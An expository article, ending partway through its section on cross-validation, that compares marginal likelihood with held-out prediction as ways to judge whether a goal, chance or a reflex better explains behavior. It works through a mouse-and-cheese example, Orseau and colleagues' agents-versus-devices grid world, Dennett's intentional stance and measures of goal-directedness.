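# Marginal likelihood or out-of-sample prediction: how to decide whether a goal explains behavior

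## Explaining behavior by a goal or by noise

People explain much of the behavior they see by goals. A chess program gives up a pawn because it is trying to win, and a mouse turns left because it wants the cheese. Usually the same behavior can also be explained without a goal, such as by chance or by a fixed reaction to something the system senses. To choose between these explanations, an observer has to compare statistical models, and the two main standards for doing so are the marginal likelihood and out-of-sample prediction. The two often agree, but when they disagree, the same record of behavior can be strong evidence for a goal by one standard and hardly any evidence by the other. Psychologists, economists, philosophers of mind and AI researchers have all faced versions of this problem, mostly under different names.

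### The mouse

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) uses an example small enough to compute by hand. A mouse starts in the middle of a row of squares, with cheese to its left or right with equal probability. The mouse knows which side the cheese is on and moves left or right. Suppose an observer watches 100 such choices, and the mouse goes to the cheese in 80 of them. For simplicity, suppose also that the cheese was on each side 50 times and the mouse went to it 40 times on each side.

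The *environment* is the set of states the mouse can be in (cheese on the left, cheese on the right) and how its actions change them. A *policy* gives the probability of each action in each state, so "go toward the cheese with probability 0.8" is a policy. A *reward function* gives each state or action a number for how much the system wants it, such as +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it.

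Under a *goal model*, the mouse pursues some reward and sometimes errs. Under a *noise model*, its choices are random draws with fixed probabilities that don't depend on where the cheese is. A *device model* is a table that maps what the mouse senses directly to what it does, so that it goes left when the smell is on the left and right when the smell is on the right. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) similarly distinguishes devices, which an observer describes by their mapping from inputs to outputs, from agents, which an observer describes by the function they optimize.

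Many systems fit both descriptions, so we have to ask which one explains the behavior better. Orseau and colleagues borrow some of their examples from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Saying that a falling stone "wants" to reach the ground does not explain why it follows a parabola, but Newton's laws do. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "start heating when the temperature is below the setting" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple. The network that proposed moves for the Go program AlphaGo only reacts to the board, but describing its reactions in full takes a huge list of numbers, while "it wants to win at Go" takes a few words.

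### Turning a goal into probabilities

A goal by itself predicts behavior that is too consistent. A mouse that wants the cheese and can smell it should get it every time, but this one missed 20 times. Rawat and Rust (2026) point out in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the best policy in this kind of decision problem almost always picks a single action in each state, whereas the policies researchers estimate from real behavior are usually somewhat random. Economists usually explain this by saying that the decision maker knows things the observer does not, so the choices only look random from outside. Machine-learning researchers often build the randomness into the policy itself.

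Under the *error-rate rule*, which Orseau and colleagues use, the system takes the best action with probability 1 − ε and spreads the remaining ε evenly over the others. With *n* actions and a single best one,

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \begin{cases} 1-\varepsilon & \text{if } a \text{ is the best action in state } s,\\[2pt] \varepsilon/(n-1) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Under the *softmax rule*, also known as the Boltzmann rule, the probability of an action grows with what the action is worth:

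$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp\big(\beta\, Q(s,a)\big)}{\sum_{a'} \exp\big(\beta\, Q(s,a')\big)}$$

Here *Q(s, a)* is the total reward, including later rewards, that the system can expect after taking action *a* in state *s*, and β sets how strongly reward influences choice. At β = 0 every action is equally likely. As β grows, the probability of choosing the best action approaches 1. For the mouse, with rewards of +1 and −1, the probability of going to the cheese is 1/(1 + e<sup>−2β</sup>), which equals 0.8 when β = ln 2 (about 0.69). Economists and machine learning researchers developed this rule independently, according to Rawat and Rust.

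Each rule has one parameter, ε or β, which sets the system's *reliability*, meaning how consistently it takes the actions that serve its goal. With two actions the rules are interchangeable, since any ε up to one half corresponds to some β. With three actions they can give different predictions. If a third direction leads to a crumb worth 0 and β stays at ln 2, the softmax mouse goes to the cheese with probability 0.57, to the crumb with 0.29 and to the empty end with 0.14. An error-rate mouse that makes as many mistakes would choose the crumb and the empty end equally often. So an observer can't make a definite prediction from "the mouse wants the cheese" without adding a theory of the mouse's mistakes, and the evidence always bears on the goal and that theory together.

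### Scoring the models

The *log score* of a model is the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. The unit is the nat, and higher (closer to zero) is better. For independent choices the scores add up. A goal model with reliability 0.8 gives probability 0.8 to each of the 80 trips to the cheese and 0.2 to each of the 20 misses, so its score is

$$80 \ln 0.8 + 20 \ln 0.2 \approx -50.0.$$

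A fair coin gives every choice probability one half, so its log likelihood over the 100 choices is 100 ln 0.5, or about −69.3. The goal model's log likelihood is 19.3 nats higher, so it makes the observed sequence more than two hundred million times as probable as the coin does. MacDermott and colleagues report the same comparison per choice, as −0.50 against −0.69. They use the gain of 0.19 to measure how goal-directed the mouse is, and it would be 0.69 for a mouse that never missed.

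No other noise model does better than the coin here, because the mouse went left exactly 50 times. This result depends on the cheese having moved around. If it had always been on the right, the noise model "go right with probability 0.8" would have scored −50.0, the same as the goal model. The device model ties with the goal model even when the cheese moves, if it slips at the same rate, because the smell and the cheese are in the same direction. The 100 choices are therefore good evidence against the coin, but they don't help decide whether the mouse has a goal or a reflex.

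There is a catch in the comparison with the coin as well. The observer got the figure of 0.8 by counting the very choices that the model then had to predict. Other settings do worse, some of them much worse:

| Reliability of the goal model | Log score on the 100 choices |
|---|---|
| 0.5 (same as a fair coin) | −69.3 |
| 0.7 | −52.6 |
| 0.8 | −50.0 |
| 0.9 | −54.5 |
| 0.99 | −92.9 |

An observer who had committed in advance to a reliability of 0.99 would have had to prefer the coin. If the observer can set the reliability after seeing the data, the goal model never fits worse than the coin, because 0.5 is one of the allowed values. For example, a mouse that chooses at random might reach the cheese 54 times out of 100. With the reliability set to 0.54, the goal model's log-likelihood is 0.3 nats higher than the coin's, though the mouse had no goal. The margin is small because the model has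 only one adjustable parameter. It grows if the observer can also choose the reward function afterwards from a long list.

Methods differ in how they correct a goal model's score for having been fitted to the choices it explains. MacDermott and colleagues make no correction and use whichever reliability predicts best. That is harmless in the case for which they define their measure, where the observer knows the policy exactly, but with a sample of 100 choices it lets luck affect the score. Orseau and colleagues average the goal model's probability over all possible error rates, so the error rates that predict badly lower the score. Another observer might keep the fitted reliability of 0.8 and test it on choices that were not used to fit it. The choice between marginal likelihood and out-of-sample prediction is largely a choice between these last two corrections.

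### Finding the reward

So far the goal has been obvious. When it isn't, researchers look for it with *inverse reinforcement learning*. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and finds a policy that earns high reward. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) posed the inverse problem as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behavior. The researcher tries a reward function, works out the policy it implies in the environment, compares that policy with the observed behavior, and adjusts the reward function until the two match as closely as possible. The largest application that Rawat and Rust know of used a model with 360 million parameters to infer the route preferences of Google Maps users from 110 million trips.

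Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from behavior, does not give a unique answer. If the researcher assumes perfectly optimal behavior, a reward of zero everywhere fits any record, because it makes every policy optimal. Other assumptions about how reward leads to behavior rule out that solution but still leave many others. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) considers three assumptions, optimality and two softmax-like rules, and under each of them many reward functions remain possible even when the policy is fully known. The method also assumes that there is a goal to find. MacDermott and colleagues distinguish the problem of identifying which goal a system optimizes from their own question, which is to what extent it optimizes one.

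Researchers accept this because they expect a reward function to carry over to new conditions. Rawat and Rust contrast models of preferences with models that only summarize behavior, and argue that models of preferences can predict the effects of changes with no close precedent. Their example is Denmark, which has long taxed new cars heavily and hardly varied the tax, so past data show little about the effect of a cut. Economists inferred Danish car buyers' preferences from their behavior under the high tax, then computed what the same people would do under a lower one. Such a calculation is only as good as the inferred preferences, which can be wrong even if they closely fit behavior under the old tax.

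### Dennett's criterion

Dennett gave the best-known criterion for explaining behavior by goals, which is that doing so predicts the behavior. *Intentional Systems* (Dennett, 1971) considers someone playing against a chess computer. The player can predict its moves far better by working out the best move, given the rules and the aim of winning, than by studying its physics or its program, which are both hopelessly complicated. Dennett calls this the *intentional stance* and applies it to a mouse too. If a cat waits at one hole and cheese lies at another, anyone can tell which way the mouse will go without running a maze experiment. This prediction doesn't have to be fitted to the mouse's past behavior, because the goals come from what mice in general need.

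In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) explains how to take the intentional stance. The observer treats the system as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want given its situation, and predicts that it will act accordingly. Dennett argues that any system whose behavior is "reliably and voluminously predictable" in this way really has beliefs and desires, and that there is nothing more to having them. He adds that observers can choose whether to take the stance, but whether it succeeds is an objective matter. The observer starts by assuming perfect rationality and revises downward as the facts require. For the mouse in the corridor, that means starting at a reliability of 1 and coming down to 0.8, which amounts to fitting the reliability to the mouse's behavior.

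Dennett saw this danger. His 1971 paper reports the behaviorist B. F. Skinner's suspicion that claims about goals are empty because they are too easy to fit to the data, and in 1981 he gives an example. The lectern in his lecture room might believe that it is at the center of the civilized world and want above all to stay there, which correctly predicts that it will stay put. Dennett rules the lectern out because everyone already knew what it would do and tailored its desires to match, so the stance added no predictive power. This is a sound reason, but it depends on when and how the observer arrived at the goal, and requiring only that the stance predict well does not take that into account.

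Dennett (1991) did not settle which predictions count either. *Real Patterns* offers two tests. Under the first, which applies to data already in hand, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than a complete listing. For the mouse, a listing of 100 left-or-right choices takes 100 bits. If the reader knows where the cheese was, a code based on the goal model takes about 72 bits (the earlier 50.0 nats converted to bits), plus the bits needed to state the goal and the figure of 0.8. Those extra bits are again the penalty for fitting. Under the second test, which applies to future data, a pattern is real if someone can get rich by betting on the next item, after allowing for a certain rate of errors.

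The betting test can end in a tie. Dennett imagines two interpreters who ascribe somewhat different beliefs and desires to the same woman. Both predict her well over the years, but they disagree about whether she will kill herself. Whichever of them turns out wrong can dismiss the failure as noise, as both have done with smaller misses, and Dennett holds that no deeper fact need decide between them. Even if he is right, his criterion doesn't specify how much a miss of that size should count against an interpretation, whereas the log score does.

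The 1971 paper already contained a further test. A mouse in a Skinner box has learned to take exactly four steps and press a bar with its nose. If the bar is moved an inch farther away, a mouse that has learned only a sequence of bodily motions will take four steps and miss the bar, while a mouse that is trying to get the food will take a fifth. The two models make the same predictions in the old box, so more data from there could not separate them. Bennett (1993), in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, wants to make something like this test a condition on all talk of goals. Suppose an animal waves its tentacles toward its mouth whenever it detects a certain chemical in the water. One rule from stimulus to response covers everything it does, so Bennett would not credit it with wanting food. He would do so if it got food by many different movements, in response to many different stimuli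 that had nothing in common except that food was available. On that view, the 80 trips to the cheese do not yet support attributing a goal, however much better the goal model scores than the coin, because they all took place in one corridor and one rule about smell covers them all.

The marginal likelihood is the probability an explanation gives to the observed behavior without being fitted to it, averaged over all values of the explanation's free parameters, such as the reliability. The explanation with the higher marginal likelihood is better by this criterion. Out-of-sample prediction instead compares the probabilities that the fitted explanations give to behavior that wasn't used in the fitting, such as more choices in the same corridor or choices in a different environment.

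## The case for marginal likelihood

To compute the marginal likelihood of "the mouse wants the cheese", an observer has to say how plausible each reliability was before the mouse made its first choice. Suppose the observer had no idea and gave equal weight to every reliability *r* from 0 to 1. A given *r* assigns the record of 80 hits and 20 misses a probability of *r*<sup>80</sup>(1 − *r*)<sup>20</sup>, and the marginal likelihood is the average of that over all values of *r*:

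$$\int_0^1 r^{80}(1-r)^{20}\,dr \;=\; \frac{1}{101\binom{100}{80}}$$

The goal model's log marginal likelihood is about −52.3. Its log likelihood at the best single reliability, 0.8, is −50.0, so averaging over reliabilities lowers its score by 2.3 nats. The coin model has no reliability parameter to average over, so its score stays at −69.3.

For any model *M* with parameters θ and any data *D*, the definition is

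$$p(D \mid M) = \int p(D \mid \theta, M)\, p(\theta \mid M)\, d\theta .$$

The weights *p*(θ | *M*) are the *prior*. Lotfi, Izmailov and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization*, describe the marginal likelihood as the probability of generating the data with parameters drawn at random from the prior.

The ratio of two models' marginal likelihoods is the *Bayes factor*. According to Mattei (2019), in *A Parsimonious Tour of Bayesian Model Uncertainty*, part of the name comes from Alan Turing, who called the ratio the "factor" during the Second World War. Multiplying it by the odds the observer gave the two models beforehand yields the *posterior odds*:

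$$\frac{p(M_1 \mid D)}{p(M_2 \mid D)} = \frac{p(D \mid M_1)}{p(D \mid M_2)} \times \frac{p(M_1)}{p(M_2)}$$

For the mouse, the Bayes factor in favor of the goal is about 23 million. An observer who began with odds of a million to one against mice caring about cheese would now give odds of about 23 to one that this mouse does.

The correction matters more for the mouse that chose at random and happened to reach the cheese 54 times. With a fitted reliability, the goal model scored 0.3 nats above the coin. Averaging over the reliability lowers its score to −71.1, which is 1.8 nats below the coin's, so the record now favors the coin by about six to one.

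### The Occam factor

There is a simple approximation for how much the averaging costs. If the data leave only a narrow range of parameter values plausible, then

$$\text{marginal likelihood} \;\approx\; \text{best fit} \times \frac{\text{width of the posterior}}{\text{width of the prior}} .$$

Statisticians call the second term the *Occam factor*, after Occam's razor, the rule that simpler explanations are better. The *posterior* is the prior after the observer has reweighted each value by how well it predicted the data. For the mouse, the posterior is a hump around 0.8 with an effective width of 0.10, compared with 1 for the prior. The Occam factor is therefore about 0.10, and its logarithm accounts for the missing 2.3 nats.

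The penalty arises because a model's probabilities for all possible records must add up to 1. The averaged goal model gives every number of hits from 0 to 100 the same probability, 1/101. An observer who committed in advance to a reliability of 0.8 would have given exactly 80 hits a probability of 0.099, about ten times as much. That observer also took a risk, because 30 hits, or 99, would have refuted the model. The averaged model spreads its probability over those results too, which leaves less for the 80 hits that occurred.

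Lotfi and colleagues give the example of Mercury's orbit. In the early twentieth century, astronomers had several explanations for its irregularities, including an undiscovered planet, orbital debris and a change to Newton's law of gravity. General relativity fit Mercury's actual orbit but could not have explained a different one, so its marginal likelihood, as calculated by Jefferys and Berger, was much higher than those of the other explanations.

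The same reasoning applies to Dennett's lectern and its tailor-made desire to stay where it is. The marginal likelihood depends on how many other desires the observer would have accepted, not on when the observer thought of this one. If twenty desires were equally plausible and only one predicted that the lectern would stay put, the goal model would give the lectern's behavior a probability of about 1/20, whereas "Lecterns don't move" gives it a probability of 1.

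The size of the penalty depends on the prior, and the uniform prior used here is a little strange. It includes mice that want the cheese but nearly always go the wrong way, so a mouse that ran away from the cheese 80 times out of 100 would also score −52.3 as a cheese-seeker. Ruling out reliabilities below one half excludes such mice and raises the original mouse's score to −51.7. That change makes little difference here, but vague priors can matter more when the evidence is close.

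### Agents and devices in a grid world

Orseau and colleagues used this standard in the best-known test of whether goals or reflexes better explain behavior. They tested it on a triangle that moves up, down, left or right through a small grid with walls and four balloons (red, green, blue and magenta). The experimenter chooses the triangle's moves, and the method computes the probability that the triangle is an agent rather than a device.

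A device responds to its *context*, which consists of its last move and the kind of cell in front of it. With four possible moves and six kinds of cell (wall, empty or one of the balloons) there are 24 contexts, and so 4<sup>24</sup>, or more than 10<sup>14</sup>, ways to assign one fixed move to each. Orseau and colleagues also allow for devices that sometimes slip. Each context has its own probabilities for the four moves, and the method averages over all possible probabilities with equal weight. After *n* visits to a context, in *k* of which the triangle made a certain move, this average predicts that move with probability

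$$\frac{k+1}{n+4}.$$

On the first visit to a context, each move has probability 1/4. If the triangle makes the same move every time it returns, the probability of that move rises to 2/5, 3/6, 4/7 and so on. The total log loss for six identical responses is 4.4 nats, compared with 8.3 for guessing at random. So the device mixture scores well when a few contexts recur and the response to each is always the same.

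On the agent side there are only four candidate goals, one for each balloon. For each goal the method works out the best moves from every square, with a reward of 1 for reaching the balloon and 0 elsewhere. It then applies the error-rate rule and averages over all error rates with equal weight. Suppose the triangle makes *T* moves, *k* of which are among the best available, and let *b<sub>t</sub>* be the number of equally good best moves at step *t*. Under a single goal the path has probability

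$$\left(\prod_{\text{best moves}} \frac{1}{b_t}\right)\left(\prod_{\text{other moves}} \frac{1}{4-b_t}\right)\frac{1}{(T+1)\binom{T}{k}} .$$

The last term is the mouse's formula again, with *T* = 100 and *k* = 80. Finally, the method averages over the four goals with a weight of 1/4 each. Not knowing which balloon the triangle is after therefore lowers the log marginal likelihood by at most ln 4, or 1.4 nats.

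Agents and devices start with equal prior odds, so the posterior odds equal the Bayes factor. Orseau and colleagues report negative log likelihoods, which are log scores with the sign reversed, so that lower is better:

| Path of the triangle | Device | Agent | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | 19.47 for device |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | 6.85 for agent |
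| Reaches the blue balloon in 66 steps where 36 would do | 83.53 | 72.04 | 11.49 for agent |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | 2.47 for device |

The first two rows match common sense. Circling is easy to describe as a reaction to the last move, and none of the four balloons helps to predict it. The agent mixture does worse on circling than random guessing, which would score about 34.7.

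In the third row, the triangle takes 30 unnecessary steps on its way to the blue balloon, yet the odds that it is an agent are almost 100,000 to one, compared with about 940 to one for the triangle that took the shortest route to the magenta balloon. Orseau and colleagues explain that the blue balloon is hard to reach, which makes up for the inefficiency. The path is also much longer, and evidence adds up over steps. An inefficient path to a distant target can therefore be stronger evidence of a goal than the shortest path to a nearby target.

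### How the candidates shape the verdict

A Bayes factor compares only the models that the observer wrote down, and the experiments show that the result can depend heavily on that choice. In a fifth path, the triangle heads for one balloon, turns away before reaching it and goes to the green one. When agents must keep one goal throughout, the agent mixture scores 92.14 against 64.49 for devices, which is overwhelming evidence for a device. Orseau and colleagues then allow the goal to change, with probability 1/(*t* + 1) at step *t*. The agent score improves to 30.30, which favors an agent by 34 nats.

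A defender of the marginal likelihood can accept this result. On a path where the goal never changes, allowing it to switch lowers the log marginal likelihood by at most ln(*t* + 1) after *t* steps, or 4.6 nats after 100 steps. Here, it raised the log marginal likelihood by 62 nats. An observer who couldn't decide beforehand between fixed and changing goals could have split the prior weight equally between them and lost at most another 0.7 nats. Still, the first verdict of "device" meant only that devices did better than agents with fixed goals.

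Extra flexibility can also count against the agent side. Orseau and colleagues considered four goals, but a triangle in a grid could be heading for any square, or for one square and then another. If the list had 4,000 equally weighted goals, the weight of the magenta balloon would drop from 1/4 to 1/4,000, lowering the agent side's log marginal likelihood by up to ln 1,000, or 6.9 nats. (This calculation is not in the paper.) The loss would be smaller if some of the new goals, such as a square just behind the balloon, predicted the same path. At worst, it would eliminate the agent side's 6.85-nat lead for the triangle that went straight to its target. That may be the right answer for an observer who would have accepted any of 4,000 goals, but it also means that the "940 to one" figure depends on the list of goals as well as on the triangle.

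The random walk shows what happens when none of the candidate explanations is right. The method gives a probability of 0.92 that the randomly moving triangle is a device. But a model that gives every move a probability of 1/4 scores 100 ln 4, or 138.6, which is better than either mixture. Orseau and colleagues do not make this comparison, because chance was not a separate candidate. If it had been, with the same prior weight as the other two, the posterior probability would have been about 0.95 for chance and about 0.05 for "device".

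The device mixture already included chance in a sense, since a device can respond at random in every context. But the mixture also spreads its weight over all the other ways of responding, and the triangle visited eight contexts, each with its own set of probabilities. The Occam factor therefore correctly lowered the score of an explanation far more flexible than the data required, but the comparison didn't include the simple explanation that should have benefited.

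Mattei warns more generally that when none of the candidates is any good, a posterior probability close to one only means that a model "seems less useless than the rest". Vehtari, Simpson and colleagues (2018) go further in *Limitations of "Limitations of Bayesian leave-one-out cross-validation for model selection"*. They argue that as data accumulate, the marginal likelihood will select one wrong model out of several with high confidence, whereas leave-one-out cross-validation, which predicts each observation from all the others, can leave the choice open.

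Gronau and Wagenmakers (2019), in *Rejoinder*, reply that using Bayes' rule does not require assuming that one of the candidates is true. The rule ranks the candidates relative to each other, given what the observer knows. They add that if even the best candidate describes the data badly, researchers should look for better models and add them to the comparison. This is a fair description of the mathematics, but the observer still has to check separately that the top-ranked candidate describes the data well. When the candidates are goals, the easiest check is to always include chance as one of the candidates.

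### Weighting goals by description length

A long list of goals is less of a problem if the goals don't all have the same weight. The general version of the proposal by Orseau and colleagues gives a prior weight of 2<sup>−ℓ</sup> to a description ℓ bits long, so each extra bit lowers the log prior by ln 2, or 0.69 nats. A short goal like "Reach the magenta balloon" keeps a substantial weight however many complicated goals are also on the list, while a long one that names a different square for every minute of the day starts with almost none. This weighting, applied to every goal or device that a computer program can express, is called the *Solomonoff prior*, after Ray Solomonoff. MacDermott and colleagues describe the method of Orseau and colleagues as using this prior over goals, but the experiments gave the four balloons equal weight.

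Mattei points out that Bayesian model comparison now has two versions of Occam's razor. One is this preference for simple hypotheses in the prior, and the other is the Occam factor, which applies even when the prior gives all models equal probability.

If the observer applies description lengths to devices too, the evidence for an agent over a device has a fixed limit, no matter how long the observer watches. A device's program can be a general-purpose planner with a goal written into it, so any agent can be redescribed as a device by adding the planner's code. The evidence for the agent can therefore never exceed the length of that code. If the planner takes 1,000 bits, the limit is 693 nats.

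Orseau and colleagues therefore consider a *speed prior*, which also penalizes programs for the time they need to run. This heavily penalizes a device that plans, but the agent model's planning time isn't counted, so almost everything may now look like an agent. They suggest correcting for this by doubling the penalty on the goal's description, to 2<sup>−2ℓ</sup>. They offer this as one example of a correction, and it is hard to see why the factor should be exactly two. The comparison between goals and reflexes is sensitive to such choices of penalty.

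The length of a description also depends on the language. "Get the cheese" is a short goal in a language with a word for cheese. If the language only has words for left, right and chemical concentrations, that goal is long, and "turn toward the stronger smell" may be shorter. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) note in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that switching languages changes description lengths by at most a constant, the length of a translation program. But that constant can be arbitrarily large. Someone could design a language in which a favorite hypothesis is the single symbol "0" and everything else is extremely long. They call the question of what makes a language reasonable "a long-standing open problem".

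Orseau and colleagues answer that the influence of the prior quickly fades as evidence comes in. This is right for hypotheses that make different predictions, because the constant stays the same while the evidence grows with every step. But the prior can still decide the result when the record is short. The 6.85 nats from the straight path equal just under 10 bits, so a language that makes the description of the magenta goal 10 bits longer, without changing the length of the devices, reverses the result. And when two hypotheses make the same predictions, the influence of the prior never fades. Armstrong and Mindermann show that a mouse that wants cheese and pursues it competently behaves exactly like one that hates cheese and always does what is worst by its own preferences, and that the second mouse takes hardly any longer to describe.

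Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, replace the length of the description with something easier to count. They call a reward function simple if it is *sparse*, which means that it attaches a reward to only a few states or transitions and almost nothing to the others. Their measure of how goal-directed a policy π is has the form of a Bayes factor:

$$G(\pi) = \frac{P(\pi \mid \text{draw a random reward function, then a policy that is best for it})}{P(\pi \mid \text{draw a policy at random})}$$

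In the sparse version, the first step assigns a reward to only a few randomly chosen transitions. Xu and Rivera can't sum the numerator over all reward functions, so they estimate the ratio with a classifier. They generate many policies, half in each of the two ways, and train the classifier to tell the two groups apart. If the classifier assigns probability *p* to a policy having come from a reward function, then *G* = *p*/(1 − *p*).

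They tried this in 10,000 small random environments with ten states and four actions. The most informative clue was whether a policy stays in the same state. Policies that came from a reward function stayed put less often and tended to go where more states were within reach. These clues largely disappeared in less orderly environments, where each action led to every state with some random probability. Xu and Rivera drew 10,000 reward functions for one such environment. The best policies were spread about as evenly as random ones, and the most common policy turned up only one to three times. Making the rewards sparser did not change this. If the best policies are spread that evenly, *G* is close to 1 for every policy, and no behavior in that environment is evidence for a goal.

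Counting rewarded states also still partly depends on language. Getting the cheese counts as one rewarded state if the observer's list of states has an entry "at the cheese", but as two if the list records the mouse's position and the cheese's position separately.

Xu and Rivera also summarize a measure by Vanessa Kosoy that compares two description lengths directly. It takes the length of the shortest program that achieves a goal at least as well as the system does, and subtracts the length of the goal's description, including the language it is written in. The system's score is the largest difference that any goal produces. A strong Go player would score high, because every program that plays as well is long and "win at Go" is short. A random policy would score close to zero. Unlike the marginal likelihood, this measure uses the most favorable goal instead of averaging over goals. Because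 it involves a search over all possible goals and languages, it is more a definition than a method.

### What its defenders claim for it

Given all these choices, an observer might wonder why the marginal likelihood deserves its central place. One argument is that it uses every observation as a test. Gronau and Wagenmakers point out that the probability of a whole record is the product of one-step-ahead predictions:

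$$p(y_1,\dots,y_n \mid M) = p(y_1 \mid M)\; p(y_2 \mid y_1, M)\cdots p(y_n \mid y_1,\dots,y_{n-1}, M)$$

With the uniform prior, the goal model gives a probability of 1/2 that the mouse reaches the cheese on its first trip. If it does, the probability for the second trip is 2/3, and if it succeeds again, the probability for the third is 3/4. The model predicts each choice before being updated on it. The product of the probabilities it gives to all 100 observed choices is the marginal likelihood from the start of this section, whatever the order of hits and misses. The marginal likelihood therefore measures how well the model predicts each choice from the earlier ones, and the observer doesn't have to set any data aside.

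Fong and Holmes (2019), in *On the marginal likelihood and cross-validation*, proved that when the order of the observations doesn't matter, the log marginal likelihood equals the sum of the average scores on held-out test sets of every possible size, from a single observation to the whole data set. Ordinary cross-validation uses only one size. Mattei finds it a bit odd to include test sets as large as the whole data set, since the model then has no data left to learn from and predicts from its prior alone. These predictions are why the marginal likelihood depends so much on the prior.

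Gronau and Wagenmakers object that leave-one-out cross-validation uses the future to predict the past. They consider this a fault with any data, because even participants in an experiment arrive one after another. The objection is harder to dismiss for behavior that unfolds step by step, such as a path through a grid, where the order of the observations matters. However, their opponents had already pointed out that some versions of cross-validation preserve this order.

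The marginal likelihood also penalizes complexity through the averaging itself, so it needs no separate penalty. A flexible model's best fit is always at least as good as that of a restricted model it contains, but the marginal likelihood can still favor the restricted one, as Lotfi and colleagues note. In the tie between the cheese-seeking mouse and the mouse that follows the smell, suppose the device model is a table in the style of Orseau and colleagues, with one probability for "smell on the left" and another for "smell on the right". This model has two numbers to average over, while the goal model has one. The log marginal likelihood is −54.0 for the device model and −52.3 for the goal model, which favors the goal by about five to one.

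This result slightly favors the goal, but the advantage depends on how the observer writes the device. If the observer writes it as the single rule "go toward the smell", with one slip rate, it has the same marginal likelihood as the goal model. Bennett, who saw no goal where one rule covers all the behavior, would call this the fair way to write the device. The averaging automatically penalizes the flexibility in a model as written, but the observer still decides how to write it.

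The third argument concerns what happens as data accumulate. Gronau and Wagenmakers (2018), in *Limitations of Bayesian Leave-One-Out Cross-Validation for Model Selection*, propose three requirements for any measure of support. If a simple law is true and all the data agree with it, the data should support the law, more data should support it more, and the support should grow without limit. Their first example is a law such as "all ravens are black". The rival model gives equal prior weight to every possible proportion of black ravens. After *n* ravens, all black, the law has a marginal likelihood of 1 and the rival has 1/(*n* + 1), so the Bayes factor for the law is *n* + 1, which grows without limit. Under leave-one-out cross-validation, support for the law levels off.

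This matters for goals because "it has no goal" is usually the simpler claim, and an observer should be able to find evidence for it as well as against it. If a mouse reaches the cheese exactly half the time, the Bayes factor in favor of the coin model over a goal model of unknown reliability is 8 after 100 choices, 25 after 1,000 and 80 after 10,000. It grows without limit, but only in proportion to the square root of the number of choices. Evidence for a real goal builds up much faster. For the mouse with 80 hits in 100 choices, the Bayes factor in favor of the goal model was 23 million.

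Chib and Kuffner (2016) study consistency in general in *Bayes factor consistency*. A Bayes factor is consistent if, as data accumulate, it goes to infinity when the first model is the best one and to zero when the second is. Consistency doesn't help when two models make the same predictions in every situation the observer sees. If the cheese were always on the right, for instance, the goal model and the noise model would still be tied after a million choices.

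Gronau and Wagenmakers add in their rejoinder that psychologists build models to find out how the mind works. The parameters stand for psychological quantities, and existing theories give some indication of their likely values. A prior that expresses those theories is therefore part of the hypothesis under test. Anyone who worries about the prior can repeat the analysis with other reasonable priors and see whether the conclusion changes. Researchers who fit the models before comparing them no longer compare the theories as originally proposed. Gronau and Wagenmakers make this complaint in their 2018 paper about leave-one-out cross-validation, which fits both models to all the observations but one before testing them on the one left out. The more flexible model benefits more from this fitting.

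Lotfi and colleagues, who criticize the marginal likelihood, still think it is well suited to choosing between fixed hypotheses, such as general relativity and an undiscovered planet. They object to using it to predict which model will perform best after training. A model with a very broad prior gives the first few observations a low probability, and those low probabilities remain in the product. The model can therefore lose the comparison even if it learns quickly and predicts all later observations better than its rival.

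## The case for held-out prediction

An observer who wants to predict what the mouse will do tomorrow will use a model already fitted to today's 100 choices. Defenders of held-out prediction therefore fit a goal model first, then judge it by the probabilities it gives to behavior that was not used to fit it. *Cross-validation FAQ* (Vehtari, 2020) recommends this even to researchers who are not interested in forecasting. If a goal model predicts held-out choices no better than a coin flip, its use of the cheese's position does not help predict what the mouse will do.

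### Cross-validation

Observers often can't collect new behavior, so they set aside some of the data they have. In *k-fold cross-validation*, the observer splits the data into *k* parts (often ten), fits the model to all parts but one, scores its predictions of the remaining part, and repeats this for each part in turn. In *leave-one-out cross-validation*, each part is a single observation.

Both methods estimate the *expected log predictive density*, or elpd. This is the log score that the fitted model would get, on average, on a new data set of the same size from the same source. Vehtari, Gelman and Gabry (2016), in *Practical Bayesian model evaluation using leave-one-out cross-validation and WAIC*, define it as

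$$\text{elpd} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \int p_t(\tilde y_i)\, \log p(\tilde y_i \mid y)\, d\tilde y_i ,$$

where *y* is the observed data, *ỹ<sub>i</sub>* is a new observation and *p<sub>t</sub>* is the true process that generates it. Nobody knows *p<sub>t</sub>*, so the leave-one-out estimate uses the observed data in its place:

$$\text{elpd}_{\text{loo}} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(y_i \mid y_{-i}) .$$

Here *y<sub>−i</sub>* stands for all the data except observation *i*. In the mouse example, the model starts with every reliability equally plausible. It forecasts each of the 80 trips to the cheese from the other 79 trips and the 20 misses, which gives a probability of 80/101. Each miss similarly gets 20/101. The log probabilities sum to −51.0, which is one nat below the best fit of −50.0 and a little above the log marginal likelihood of −52.3. The coin still scores −69.3.

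The goal model is therefore 18.3 nats ahead, but another 100 choices would have given a somewhat different lead. To estimate how different, the observer takes the difference *d<sub>i</sub>* between the two models' scores on each observation and computes

$$\text{se} = \sqrt{n \operatorname{Var}(d_i)} .$$

Relative to the coin, the goal model gains 0.46 nats on each trip to the cheese and loses 0.93 on each miss, so its lead has a standard error of 5.6 nats and is more than three times that size. For the mouse that chose at random and happened to reach the cheese 54 times, the goal model scores 0.7 nats below the coin, with a standard error of 0.8.

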